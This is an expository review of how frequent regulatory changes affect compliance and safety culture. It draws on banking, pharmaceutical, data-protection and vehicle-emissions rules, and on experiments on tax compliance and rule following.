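# How frequent rule changes affect compliance and safety culture in high-stakes technical organizations

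## The question and the terms

Banks, drug manufacturers, chemical plants and hospitals work under rules that limit the harm their technology can do. Regulators revise these rules, sometimes after an accident and sometimes because the technology has changed. Researchers in law, economics, psychology and safety science study how organizations respond, including whether they change their technical work or mostly their paperwork. Each revision takes time that people could spend looking for hazards, but a rule that is never revised will eventually apply to equipment nobody uses. Governments now face the same trade-off with artificial intelligence, which changes within months.

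Suppose a team of engineers makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. A rule requires every pump to sound an alarm when a nurse enters a dose above a fixed limit. The team spends five months building and testing the alarm. Six weeks after the software ships, the regulator revises the rule so that the limit must depend on the patient's weight and the manufacturer must record every alarm a nurse overrides.

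One manager gives the engineers time to rework the check. They read the first override records and find that nurses on one ward dismiss the alarm dozens of times a day because the limit for a common painkiller is unsuitable for heavier patients, so they correct the limit. At a rival firm with the same deadline, the manager has the engineers add a weight field that nurses may leave blank, writes a two-page policy on overrides and sends the staff on an online course. Nobody there reads the override records, but an inspector who asked both firms for their documents would receive much the same set from each.

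Organizations may often face a new revision before they have finished implementing the last one. Family Wealth Report cites a finding by CUBE, a company that sells compliance software to financial firms, that organizations take more than a year on average to implement a regulatory change fully. CUBE has a commercial interest in that number, but if it is roughly right, firms subject to a rule that changes every year will regularly still be implementing one version when the next arrives.

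### What organizations do with a rule

The reworked alarm is an example of substantive compliance, in which the organization changes what it builds or does in a way that reduces the risk the rule addresses. The optional weight field is an example of symbolic compliance, in which the organization produces policies, forms and training that signal obedience but leaves the underlying practice unchanged. Substantive compliance can also involve paperwork. Both firms kept override records, and at one of them the engineers used the records to find the fault.

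Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal procedures and its daily work. If the rival firm's manual prescribes a weekly review of overrides, and three years later no engineer has ever done one, the procedure and the work have decoupled. A gap in the first month after a revision may only be a delay, so a researcher who visits once, soon after a change, can easily confuse delay with decoupling.

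A firm can also obey a rule's wording but escape its burden through regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging activities, models or locations without reducing the risk the rule targets. The 1988 international bank rules required no capital against unused credit lines of up to one year, so banks sold customers 364-day lines and renewed them.

Compliance culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how people in an organization treat its rules, especially when nobody is checking. A technician working alone at night shows such a habit by rerunning a failed test even though nobody would notice if they copied out yesterday's passing result. Compliance culture overlaps with safety culture, accident researchers' term for an organization's habits towards hazards, whether or not a rule covers them. Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Stimulating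 Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* between compliance, or following the rules, and ethical behaviour, or doing the right thing regardless of the rules. One of the main worries about constant revision is that it secures compliance but damages ethical behaviour, for instance through crowding out, in which outside controls weaken people's own motive to act well.

### Prescriptive and management-based rules

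The work a revision causes depends on the kind of rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of work at which the regulator steps in. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, govern what a firm does by naming the specific steps to take. Management-based rules govern how a firm plans by requiring it to analyse its own risks and to write and follow its own plan. Performance-based rules govern the result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and leave the method to the firm.

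Meat inspection in the United States shows the contrast. Federal inspectors long relied on the look and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they could control those hazards, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading falls outside the limit. Each plant chooses its own limits and equipment. Inspectors may read the resulting plan and all its records, but they need not approve the plan beforehand.

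Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms are similar and whose technology is stable, and that performance rules suit harms that a regulator can measure cheaply. Management-based rules, which require firms to plan how they will control risks, are best justified where neither condition holds. Their weakness is that a firm can write a good plan and ignore it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals even requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry out the plan.

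Management-based rules also make it harder to say what counts as a rule change. The 1992 federal rule on chemical process safety requires firms to update their operating procedures whenever the process or the available knowledge changes, to certify them every year, and to audit compliance every three years. Plant operators may therefore see their instructions change every few months even though the federal rule has not changed for years.

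### The rules of three industries

Bank capital is money, mainly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum amounts, which bind banks once national authorities write them into law. Colliard and Georg (2023), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, show that the first accord, Basel I of 1988, works almost like a computer program. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results and must hold capital of at least 8% of the total. An ordinary $100 company loan has a weight of 100% and so requires $8 of capital, while a $100 claim on a bank in a developed country has a weight of 20% and requires $1.60. Basel II, in 2004, let large banks estimate the risks with their own models, so they had some influence over how much capital they had to hold.

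Good manufacturing practice is a set of rules on how companies make medicines. It requires clean rooms, calibrated equipment, trained staff, written procedures and a record of every batch. Regulators control the process because a laboratory can test only a sample of each batch. In American law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker broke these rules, even if the drug is sound. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules through inspections. Inspectors give the company a list of objectionable conditions, and in serious cases the FDA issues a public warning letter. The American rules require "current" good practice, so the standard can rise as the industry's methods improve, without any change to the text.

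Before a medicine goes into production, its sponsor, usually a drug company, writes a clinical trial protocol for testing it on people. The protocol sets who may take part, what doses they receive, what the staff measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. An ethics committee must approve the protocol. It must also approve later amendments before hospitals act on them, except where patients face immediate danger. Many amendments come from the sponsor rather than a regulator, but they still bind the doctors and nurses who run the trial.

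The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations use information about identifiable people. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. This gave firms a transition period of about two years between the rule's publication and the date from which they had to follow it. A company needs a lawful ground, such as consent, for each use of personal data, and must assess high-risk uses in advance and be able to demonstrate that it complies. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Much of the GDPR is management-based, since it requires "appropriate" safeguards and leaves firms to work out what those are. Studies of its introduction measure the effect of one large reform rather than of frequent small ones.

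### Change, complexity, strictness and uncertainty

People who complain about "too much regulation" may mean any of four things. Change frequency is the number of binding rule changes an organization must adjust to in a given period. Rule complexity is how many parts a rule has and how many other rules it depends on. Strictness, or stringency, is how much a rule requires. For environmental policy, the OECD's *How Stringent Are Environmental Policies?* defines it as the explicit or implicit cost of environmentally harmful behaviour. Regulatory uncertainty is not knowing what the rules will require or when.

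Any one of frequency of change, complexity, stringency and uncertainty can be high while the others are low. The three Basel accords run to 30, 347 and 616 pages, according to Georg and Colliard's slides *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (2024). Their complexity rose steeply, although a new accord came only about once a decade. Conversely, a very simple rule can change often, as when a regulator alters one exposure limit every January. A total ban on a substance is strict, short and stable. Uncertainty can be severe when no rule has changed, as when a proposal waits years for a court ruling, and slight under constant change if the authority has published the timetable well ahead. OECD research on green innovation, which Management of Environmental Quality's *New OECD Report on environmental policy design* summarizes, treats stringency and predictability as separate features and finds that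 the most effective policies have both.

The complexity of rules, the frequency of changes and uncertainty about future rules are separate problems, so a study of one is weak evidence about the others. If bank staff make more mistakes under a 600-page accord than under a 30-page one, that doesn't show how they would cope with a 30-page accord that changed every quarter. The remedies also differ. Earlier notice reduces uncertainty but not the number of changes, and simplifying a rulebook is itself a change that staff must adapt to.

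In practice, frequent change, strictness, complexity and uncertainty tend to occur together, which is the main difficulty in reading the evidence. Rule changes add to complexity over time because authorities layer new rules on old ones and seldom remove any. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) compares the result to technical debt, the programmers' term for quick fixes that make a system ever harder to maintain. A big reform usually raises strictness, complexity and uncertainty at once, so comparing firms before and after it shows only their combined effect.

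Some well-known measures of complexity include rule change by design. *The Tax Complexity Index* (Hoppe, Schanz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed tax consultants and ranked 100 countries using 933 responses. The index scores each part of the tax code on five drivers of complexity, including "change", which has roughly a fifth of the weight in the tax-code half of the index. A country could therefore score high on the index even if its tax rules had not changed for a decade.

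### How researchers measure them

Counting amendments is an obvious but imprecise way to measure how often rules change. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, counts an average of 417 changes a year to the US tax code, most of which will not affect any given firm. That total gives a corrected cross-reference the same weight as a new tax and leaves out changes made through guidance or court rulings.

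Companies that sell compliance services publish much larger figures. Thomson Reuters counted 8,704 "regulatory alerts" in 2008 and 57,364 in 2018, but this series is a poor measure of changes in binding rules. The material behind the service includes speeches, news releases and consultation papers, and another Thomson Reuters brochure lists pending bills and presidential speeches, none of which are binding. The company also monitored 50 organizations in 2008 and 982 in 2018, so alerts per organization fell from about 174 to 58 even though total alerts rose nearly sevenfold. That fall doesn't show that regulators slowed down, because the organizations added later may publish less.

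Researchers measure a rule's complexity by analysing its text. Page and word counts are easy to obtain, but Hoppe and colleagues point out that extra words may explain a rule and so make it simpler to follow. Colliard and Georg tested several measures by generating random rules in the style of Basel I, giving participants a bank's balance sheet, and recording how often they miscalculated its risk-weighted assets and how long a correct answer took. Of five measures other than length, only two helped to explain performance beyond what length explained: the number of words that impose an obligation, and a measure based on the number of distinct items a reader has to handle. The experiment varied only complexity, and its participants worked with short, self-contained rules, whereas a compliance officer has to read each rule against all the others. Some researchers try to capture these links between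 rules by mapping how often legal texts cite one another.

Strictness is even harder to measure. *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency* identifies four obstacles that better data alone would not remove. Rules cover many things at once. Heavy pollution can lead to strict rules as well as result from lax ones. A country with many steelworks spends more on compliance than a country with many banks, even under identical law. Rules also often exempt old plants but not new ones.

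Sinclair and Xie's *Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation* (2021) tracks uncertainty with monthly indexes built from 493,418 articles in seven leading American newspapers. Such indexes reflect what journalists write about the whole country, which may differ greatly from what one engineering team knows about its own next deadline. They probably also overlap with broader measures of political risk and economic policy uncertainty, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing Regulatory Uncertainty with Other Policy Measures* (2022) acknowledges.

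Researchers must also measure how organizations respond, and they mostly choose between using official records and asking people. Ishwardat and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of how regulators influence firms. Of the 24 that looked only at compliance, 13 used registered behaviour, such as pollution data from a regulator's database, and nine used what firms or staff reported about themselves. Only 11 of the 35 considered ethical behaviour, and all but one took place solely in Western countries.

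Inspection findings record actual violations, but their number also depends on how often inspectors come and what they look for, and firms tidy up before a visit. A rule change also changes what counts as a violation, so a jump in findings afterward may mean that practice got worse or only that inspectors were applying new criteria.

Staff surveys can reveal beliefs and habits that inspectors don't see, but people who cut corners have reason to deny it, and even honest respondents forget things. These limits matter most when measuring compliance culture, because it concerns what people do when nobody is checking, which inspections don't record.

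## Why changing rules might weaken or strengthen safety work

Records and surveys show only roughly how organizations respond to rules, so it helps to work out in advance what effects frequent change should have and how it would produce them. Researchers have proposed some mechanisms that would weaken safety work and others that would strengthen it. Almost none of the research behind these mechanisms examines how often regulators change rules. It covers changes that firms chose for themselves, vague laws, or outside control in general, so its findings may not apply to frequent revision.

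### Routines, attention and motive

*Organizational Routines* (Feldman, 2000) cites a definition of a routine as something an organization has learned to do repeatedly in a particular setting. For example, after a few months, a technician who calibrates pressure sensors knows what a normal reading looks like and which sensor tends to drift, and has attention to spare for anything odd. A new procedure takes up that attention for a while because the technician has to concentrate on the steps. If revisions arrive faster than people can learn them, nobody frees up enough attention to notice odd readings.

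Change seems to carry an immediate risk. *Resetting The Clock* (1993) followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that organizational change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of going out of business. But no regulator imposed a stream of new rules on these newspapers, and business failure is very different from a safety lapse.

Routines may also be sturdier than the sensor example implies. Feldman observed a hiring routine that changed but remained recognizably the same. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, argue that the ability to change continuously is critical to a firm's success in fast-moving industries. They cite Hewlett-Packard, which turned from an instrument maker into a computer company through steady product innovation. Klarner and Raisch, in *Move to the Beat*, found that European insurers that changed at regular intervals outperformed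 those that changed irregularly, and that rhythm and frequency had distinct effects on performance. If that carries over to regulation, four revisions a year on known dates might do less damage than two without warning. All three studies concern changes in firms' own products, practices or strategy.

Revisions also use up attention. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* cites estimates that US companies spend 3.2% of working hours on regulatory compliance. That average covers all compliance work, including work on rules that aren't changing, and it hides how unevenly the work is distributed. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, notes that even removing a rule requires companies to update procedures, reconfigure systems, retrain employees and revise documents. If this takes a plant's only safety engineer three weeks, four revisions a year take twelve weeks, nearly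 a quarter of the engineer's time, and the plant's equipment is safer only if the revisions improve the rules. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies try to develop AI responsibly, warns that without attention to capacity, compliance may turn into symbolic documentation.

Many engineers check their work carefully because they'd be ashamed to hurt somebody. According to crowding-out theory, outside control can weaken this motive, because people may read the control as a sign of distrust or come to feel that whoever writes the rules is now responsible for safety. A rule covers only the situations its authors thought of, and conscientious engineers also worry about the others, so weakening their motive can reduce total care even as recorded compliance rises. The theory also allows that people may try harder if they see a control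 as help with something they already care about.

Crowding-out theory compares having a control with not having one, so it doesn't directly predict how often the control should change. Frequent revision could plausibly make things worse if it makes rules look arbitrary. A technician who hears in March that a valve check is essential, and in September that it is unnecessary, may stop connecting the rules with the hazard. A short explanation of what the regulator learned in between might prevent that.

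### How firms come to define compliance

Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that decoupling, in which an organization's formal structures differ from its daily work, is fairly normal. Schools, hospitals and companies depend on outsiders who expect certain formal structures, but those structures often fit the work badly. An organization can keep outsiders' confidence by maintaining the structures on paper while staff solve practical problems informally. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers tend to make inspection a formality. The people involved needn't be cynical, and many work hard to make things run properly.

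The sociolegal scholar Lauren Edelman extended this idea to the law itself. Her theory of legal endogeneity holds that the organizations a law is supposed to control end up shaping what the law means. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out the steps Edelman traced in American employment law. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but did not define it, so company lawyers and personnel managers had to decide what the ban required. They mostly aimed to reduce the risk of lawsuits. They wrote policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and these measures spread from firm to firm. Employees with a grievance went to a company officer instead of a judge, and management lawyers could use the internal procedure to resist a claim. Eventually lawyers, employees and judges saw the procedures as compliance. Judges first mentioned them, later treated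 them as relevant evidence, and in some cases accepted their existence alone as enough to show that the firm had not discriminated.

Waldman emphasizes that vague goals are most vulnerable when the law also rewards processes. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Many management-based rules likewise combine a broad goal, such as "appropriate" safeguards, with a duty to keep records. Waldman concluded from interviews with engineers and privacy staff that data protection law is developing in the same way.

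Court opinions support the last step of the theory. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) examined federal discrimination opinions from the first 35 years after the 1964 act and found that judges increasingly deferred to company structures as those structures became standard. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a structure without examining whether it was adequate. Some of that difference may arise because judges defer more readily when the employer has the better case, and a statistical analysis of written opinions can't completely rule this out.

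Krieger and colleagues suggest that judges use such structures as a mental shortcut, and that people are more likely to use shortcuts under time pressure. An inspector who must learn a new version of a rule every few months may be under similar pressure, and checking that a policy exists is much quicker than finding out whether anyone follows it. But some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring and promotion goals with timetables, for which the employer was accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little.

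Frequent revision could strengthen or weaken legal endogeneity, the process by which organizations' own compliance practices shape what the law is taken to mean. Compliance staff interpret the new wording in each version before any court or inspector does. But judges' deference to these practices grew over decades, and a regulator that revised its rule every two years could stop accepting a useless training course before everyone took it for granted. This would work only if the regulator removed the course from the list of acceptable evidence, since adding another document to the list would make the problem worse.

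Regulators may also have more say over what rules mean than Edelman's account suggests. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that firms and regulators together construct the meaning of open-ended regulatory terms. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar process in the EU's AI Act, whose abstract requirements leave room for negotiation among the groups they affect. Such negotiation takes time, so a vague rule that changes often could be the hardest kind to interpret. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Edelman's theory to AI and warns about review boards and training that change little in practice, but it also sees advantages in stable, versioned sets of rules and in professional management of the changes between versions.

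Decoupling can also fade if the rule doesn't change. Abdurakhmonov, Bolton and Ridge propose a model, summarized in the University of Arkansas' *Researchers Show How Regulatory Compliance Fluctuates* (2019), in which firms comply when they expect an audit and slip back afterwards. Over several audits, this switching becomes inefficient and managers attached to the old routines leave. The firm then settles into steady compliance. The model favours unannounced inspections at short intervals, but it also implies that impatient regulators can disrupt the process. The argument is conceptual and not based on data. If it is right, frequent inspections would encourage steady compliance but frequent rule changes would hinder it, because a firm can't settle into following a rule that differs at every audit.

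### What goes wrong when rules stay the same

A rule that never changes can gradually stop reflecting the risk it was written to address. European car tests provide an unusually long record of this. The EU sets manufacturers' carbon dioxide targets using laboratory tests, and researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) compare the official results with emissions on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more. The EU began to replace the test in 2017. Under the new test, the gap was about 8% for cars registered in 2018, but by 2022 it had grown to 14%.

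Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the average official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission vehicles, fell by 16%, while their emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

The record fits the idea that manufacturers learn to do well on a fixed test and have to start again when the test changes, but it doesn't prove it. Officials meant the new test to resemble ordinary driving more closely, so the gap would probably have narrowed even if no manufacturer had exploited the old test. The later growth in the gap is also less certain than it looks. The figures of 8% and 14% come from drivers who log their fuel on a German website, and ICCT (2024) used about 162,600 cars from that source. Fuel meters inside about 8 million cars show a larger gap but a slower rise, from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023. The Dutch research organization TNO (2025) found that the gap in Dutch data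 shrank from 2018 until 2022 and widened only after that.

Even at the faster rate in the website data, about 1.5 percentage points a year, the gap would take roughly another 15 years after 2022 to return to 37%. One new test a decade might be enough to limit the problem in this industry. Software that changes within months could need new tests much more often, but the car data can't show how often.

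Some rules become outdated even when no one games them. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official emissions value, mainly because the test overestimated how much of their driving would be electric. A manufacturer could follow the test procedure honestly and still get a badly misleading number. The remedy is to update the assumption, and EU rules already call for an adjustment in 2027.

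Uncertainty can also discourage gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* analyses a formal model in which a worker has two tasks and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces the reward for each, the worker has a reason to concentrate on the easy one, but if the employer conceals which task will earn more, a cautious worker spreads effort over both, though this exposes the worker to more risk. A regulator could similarly keep its safety goal fixed and vary which tests it runs. The model does not cover changes to what firms must achieve.

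Finally, a revision can make people look again at equipment they have stopped noticing, if they have time. The infusion-pump engineers did this when the new rule led them to read the override records.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm can build a real safety system with 24 person-months of work (a person-month is one employee's work for a month) and then run it with 1 person-month each month. Or it can comply on paper, with policies, forms and training, which takes 3 person-months each month. The real system saves 2 person-months each month compared with paper, so it takes less work overall only if the rule lasts more than 24 / 2 = 12 months. If the rule lasts six months, the real system takes 24 + 6 = 30 person-months and paper compliance takes 18. If the rule lasts two years, the real system takes 48 and paper compliance takes 72.

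This assumes that a revision makes the whole system useless. If two thirds of the system survives, a rebuild costs only 8 and pays for itself if the new version lasts 8 / 2 = 4 months. The firm still pays the full 24 the first time. Under revisions every six months, it would save 12 during each version and need four versions, or two years, to recover the original cost and three rebuilds, so a manager with a one-year budget might never start.

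The same calculation applies to gaming the rules. Suppose a loophole takes 10 person-months to find and saves one person-month every month. Finding it is worthwhile only if it stays open for more than 10 months, so a rule that changes every six months discourages firms from hunting for loopholes as well as from building safety systems. With these figures, a rule that lasts 11 months has the worst result, because that is long enough to make gaming worthwhile but too short to make building safety systems worthwhile.

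Loopholes may also survive a revision, wholly or partly. For a firm that already had a system or a loophole under the previous version, the table shows how many months each later version must last to make redoing the work worthwhile.

| What survives each revision | Rebuilding the system pays after | Finding the loophole again pays after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 10 months |
| Two thirds of the system | 4 months | 10 months |
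| Two thirds of the work on the loophole | 12 months | 3.3 months |
| Two thirds of both | 4 months | 3.3 months |

With revisions every six months, firms in the second row keep rebuilding their safety systems and stop looking for loopholes. Firms in the third row do the reverse. The net effect of frequent change depends on whether safety systems or loopholes carry over from one version to the next, which regulators can partly influence. If they keep the safety goal but change the test, equipment that reduces the hazard should still pass, while tricks designed for the old test should fail. If they only change the technical specifications around a badly drafted definition, the loophole survives and engineers have to rebuild the safety systems.

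If the firm doesn't know how long the rule will last, it has an added reason to wait. Suppose a court will rule in three months, with even odds of striking the rule down or confirming it for another 33 months. If the firm builds now, it saves 72 person-months if the rule survives and 6 if it doesn't, an average of 39, or 15 after subtracting the 24 that building takes. If it complies on paper until the ruling and builds only if the rule survives, it gains either 66 - 24 = 42 or nothing, an average of 21. Waiting is better by 6 person-months, though building now is still better than never building. Economists call this the option value of waiting. It comes from uncertainty about the rules, not from how often they change. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a related "whipsaw effect", in which a sudden reversal catches out institutions that changed their practices early.

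The example leaves out fines and the chance of detection. If paper compliance carries an expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance that an inspector sees through the paperwork) worth 1 person-month each month, the real system saves 3 person-months a month and breaks even after 8 months. Frequent revision might lower the chance of detection, because inspectors have to learn the new rules too. Professional pride could have an effect similar to that of fines. If engineers dislike running a sham so much that the firm loses 1 person-month each month through reduced effort and resignations, the threshold again falls from 12 months to 8. If outside control crowds out their pride, the threshold returns to 12.

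Counting the accidents a real system prevents, or the cost of redrafting paperwork at every revision, would also favour building the system. Construction time weakens the case, because four engineers need six months to do 24 person-months of work. If the rules were revised every six months, they would finish just as the rule expired.

### What the evidence would have to show

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the records of an industry.

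| Mechanism | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Routines never settle | Errors rise after a revision and fall again if the rule then stays still |
| Attention is limited | Work on hazards outside the revised rule drops when revisions come close together, most of all in small teams |
| Firms wait | Investment falls before an expected decision and recovers if the decision confirms the rule |
| Control crowds out motive | Staff do less that no rule requires, such as volunteering reports of near misses, while recorded compliance holds up |
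| Firms define compliance | Under vague rules, documents multiply and reviewers accept them, but outcomes don't improve |
| Rules go stale | Outcomes worsen as technology or its use changes, even at firms that follow the rule honestly |
| Firms game fixed rules | The gap between test results and real performance widens as the rule ages and narrows when the test changes |
| Change renews attention | Staff find more hazards after a revision, including some that the revision doesn't mention |

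A jump in findings after a revision could mean that unsettled routines are causing mistakes or that staff are looking more carefully, even if inspectors' criteria stay the same. Reports of hazards outside the revised rule would be more informative, because they should increase if change renews attention and decrease if it uses attention up. To separate gaming from staleness, a researcher could check whether the gap grows fastest at the firms with the most to gain from a good test result.

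Comparing firms before and after one large reform can reveal some of these patterns, but it can't show whether a second reform six months later would do more harm than the first. To find that out, researchers would need to compare organizations whose rules are similarly strict and complex but change at different rates.

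## Direct tests of changing and complex rules

In the experiment closest to that comparison, *Gradual or Abrupt?*, Barinas-Forero, Blanco and colleagues (2026) raised a tax rate for student participants, in one jump for some and in three steps for others. The average and final rates were the same in both groups, and the rule was equally simple, so the groups differed mainly in the number and size of the changes. The researchers also told half the participants in advance what would happen, which varied uncertainty separately from the number of changes.

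Other researchers have tested related questions in restaurants, local governments and public agencies. Most measured things such as how complex a rule was or whether it was written down, rather than how often rules changed.

### One jump or three steps

The 410 participants, students at universities in Bogotá, earned money by using a code table to turn short words into numbers. Each correct word earned one point, worth five US cents. In each of four blocks, they worked for five minutes and then declared their income to a computer in ten separate rounds. They could declare less than they had earned. The computer audited them with a probability of 20% in each round, and anyone caught paid a fine of four times the tax they had evaded.

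A student who earns 24 points at a 40% tax rate keeps 14.4 points after declaring everything. A student who declares nothing keeps all 24 unless audited, when the fine is four times the 9.6 points of tax owed, or 38.4 points. With a 20% chance of an audit, declaring nothing leaves an average of 24 - 0.2 × 38.4 = 16.3 points, which is slightly better than declaring everything but much riskier. At a 10% tax rate, declaring everything leaves a certain 21.6 points and declaring nothing leaves an average of 22.1. Someone who cared only about average earnings would never declare anything at either rate, but the students declared 57% of their income on average. They declared all of it in about 30% of decisions and none of it in 19%.

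For half the students, the rate stayed at 10% for two blocks and then jumped to 40% for the last two. For the rest, it rose by 10 percentage points per block, from 10% to 40%. Half of each group saw the whole schedule at the start, and the others learned of each change just before it took effect.

| Group | Share of income declared at 10% tax | Change at 40% tax, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
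| One jump, not told | 58.1% | -8.8 |
| One jump, told in advance | 63.2% | -7.3 |
| Three steps, not told | 64.9% | -13.0 |
| Three steps, told in advance | 63.0% | -7.6 |

The 13-point fall is weak evidence that repeated surprises do more damage than a single one. The students in that group began by declaring more than anyone else, and at the top rate they still declared about 52%, against about 49% for the students who faced one unannounced jump. Barinas-Forero and colleagues compared the uninformed groups over the last ten rounds, when everyone faced the 40% rate. The share declared differed by about 3 points, well within what chance could produce, and the share of decisions to declare nothing differed by under 2 points.

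They describe the outcomes of the two paths as statistically equivalent, which is too strong. By their own calculation, a comparison of single groups could reliably detect only differences of at least 12 percentage points in the share declared. The estimates for declaring nothing are also consistent with a true difference of about 7 points in either direction. The experiment makes a very large effect of pace unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

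Advance information had a clearer effect. At the 40% rate, 19% of uninformed students declared nothing, and informed students were 5.4 to 7.4 percentage points less likely to do so, depending on which other characteristics the estimate adjusts for. Informed students also declared a larger share of their income, by about 5 to 6 percentage points. At the 10% rate, the two groups barely differed.

This result is less certain than it sounds. Taken separately, the informed groups' differences from the uninformed jump group were significant only at the 10% level, and in some versions of the analysis they weren't significant even at that level. The statistical evidence became stronger when Barinas-Forero and colleagues combined the jump and step groups, a choice they explain by citing the results they already had. They also assigned everyone in a session to the same condition, with 16 sessions of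 about 25 students, but calculated the margins of error as if they had assigned each student separately. If one session had unusually honest students, this method would overstate how much evidence those students provide.

Informing students may have had an effect because openness made the tax seem fairer and so strengthened their own motive to pay. Barinas-Forero and colleagues favour this explanation but did not measure trust directly. The tax also went to a charity that each student chose, so any trust involved was trust in the people running the experiment. Informed students could also have planned ahead, for example by taking their risks early while the fines were small, but this is less likely because they did not behave differently from the start.

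The experiment tests whether change by itself makes people less willing to comply. It provides little evidence about how hard it is to adjust to change, because a student only had to read a new number. Unlike the firm in the break-even example, the students had built nothing that a change could destroy, and they had no other work to attend to. That may be why they encoded as many words at high tax rates as at low ones. They also decided alone, with no manager to please and no documents to produce, so the experiment could not have detected symbolic compliance. Finally, the students faced only three changes in one sitting rather than years of revision.

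Still, it is useful to separate change from uncertainty. Students who faced three announced changes declared about as much as students who faced one. Similarly, Klarner and Raisch found that insurers did better when they changed at regular intervals, although those insurers chose their own changes. If the pattern holds for safety rules, part of the harm people attribute to frequent revision may come from not knowing what comes next.

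### Who loses from a change

In *Tax compliance under tax regime changes*, Heinemann and Kocher (2010) changed the structure of a tax instead of raising it. Their 80 participants in Munich first took a quiz, and high scorers could expect higher incomes in the game that followed. Participants then declared income for ten rounds under one tax and ten under another. One tax was a flat 25%. The other was progressive, leaving the first 546 points untaxed and taking a growing share of anything above that. Heinemann and Kocher set the two taxes to raise about the same revenue. The audit probability was 15%, and the fine was three times the evaded tax.

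Students declared 59% of their income under the progressive tax and 45% under the flat one. After allowing for the difference between the taxes themselves, switching from progressive to flat was better for compliance than switching from flat to progressive. Students whose tax bill rose because of the switch evaded more afterwards, and those whose bill fell evaded less.

The change itself had no visible effect, but the design could hardly have revealed one. Everyone switched once, after round ten, and honesty was already declining from round to round. A drop in the second half might therefore reflect the switch or just boredom and experience, and Heinemann and Kocher say they cannot tell these apart. With only one switch, the experiment also cannot show how often rules should change.

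Its more useful finding is that people seem to judge a new rule against what they had before. A company that has just bought equipment to meet the old version of a rule loses from the revision, much like a student whose tax bill has gone up, even if both versions are equally strict for a newcomer. The company may feel entitled to cut corners in return. This is a guess about companies based on students, but it suggests that researchers should record who had already invested under the old rule, as well as how many revisions there were.

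The final round of Heinemann and Kocher's experiment provides weak evidence about complexity. Each student chose a tax for one last declaration with five times the usual stakes. Based on their expected incomes, 47 students should have preferred the progressive tax, but 19 of them chose the flat one. Of the other 33, only 9 mistakenly chose the progressive tax. One possible reason is that people will give up some income to avoid a complicated rule, although Heinemann and Kocher treat these results as exploratory.

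### Written rules and even-handed managers

Revisions can also change whether staff read a rule or hear about it, and whether everyone around them has to follow it. Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, tested both factors with vignettes, short invented situations in which participants say what they would do. Participants played a supervisor who could follow or break an organizational rule requiring an employee's suspension for repeated unexcused absence or lateness.

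In the first experiment, with 74 students of public administration, 68% said they would follow the rule when it was written and 36% when it was unwritten. The second experiment, with 150 public works managers, also varied whether the organization applied the rule consistently.

| Managers who would follow the rule | Applied inconsistently | Applied consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
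| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

These differences are large. Consistency raised compliance by 32 percentage points when the rule was unwritten and by 16 when it was written. However, 81% were already complying with the written rule, which left little room for a bigger gain, and the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

Borry and colleagues found a different pattern among real employees. They surveyed staff of a town and a mental health department and received 713 usable replies. One question was whether people usually obey rules they dislike. Employees who reported more written rules and more consistent application also expressed more willingness to follow rules. But consistency was associated with better attitudes only where many or all of the rules were written. The model explained just 9% of the variation in attitudes, so other factors accounted for most of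 the differences between employees. Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show whether consistency makes employees more willing to follow rules or whether those already willing are more likely to notice it.

Neither the vignettes nor the survey involved a rule that changed. In this research, a rule is consistent if managers apply it to everybody, so a rule could change every quarter and still be consistent. In practice, frequent revision may threaten both features. Staff might hear about a new version from a colleague weeks before anyone updates the manual, and the day and night shifts might temporarily follow different versions. If the vignette results carry over, people would be more inclined to ignore the rule during that time.

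The managers reported whether they would obey a rule in an imagined case that had no consequences for them. Borry and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find the suspension rule rigid and illogical, and a supervisor who refused to apply it might be showing good judgement. Whether staff understand the hazard behind a safety rule also matters a great deal, and a choice between "follow" and "break" does not measure that.

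### Rules with many parts and many links

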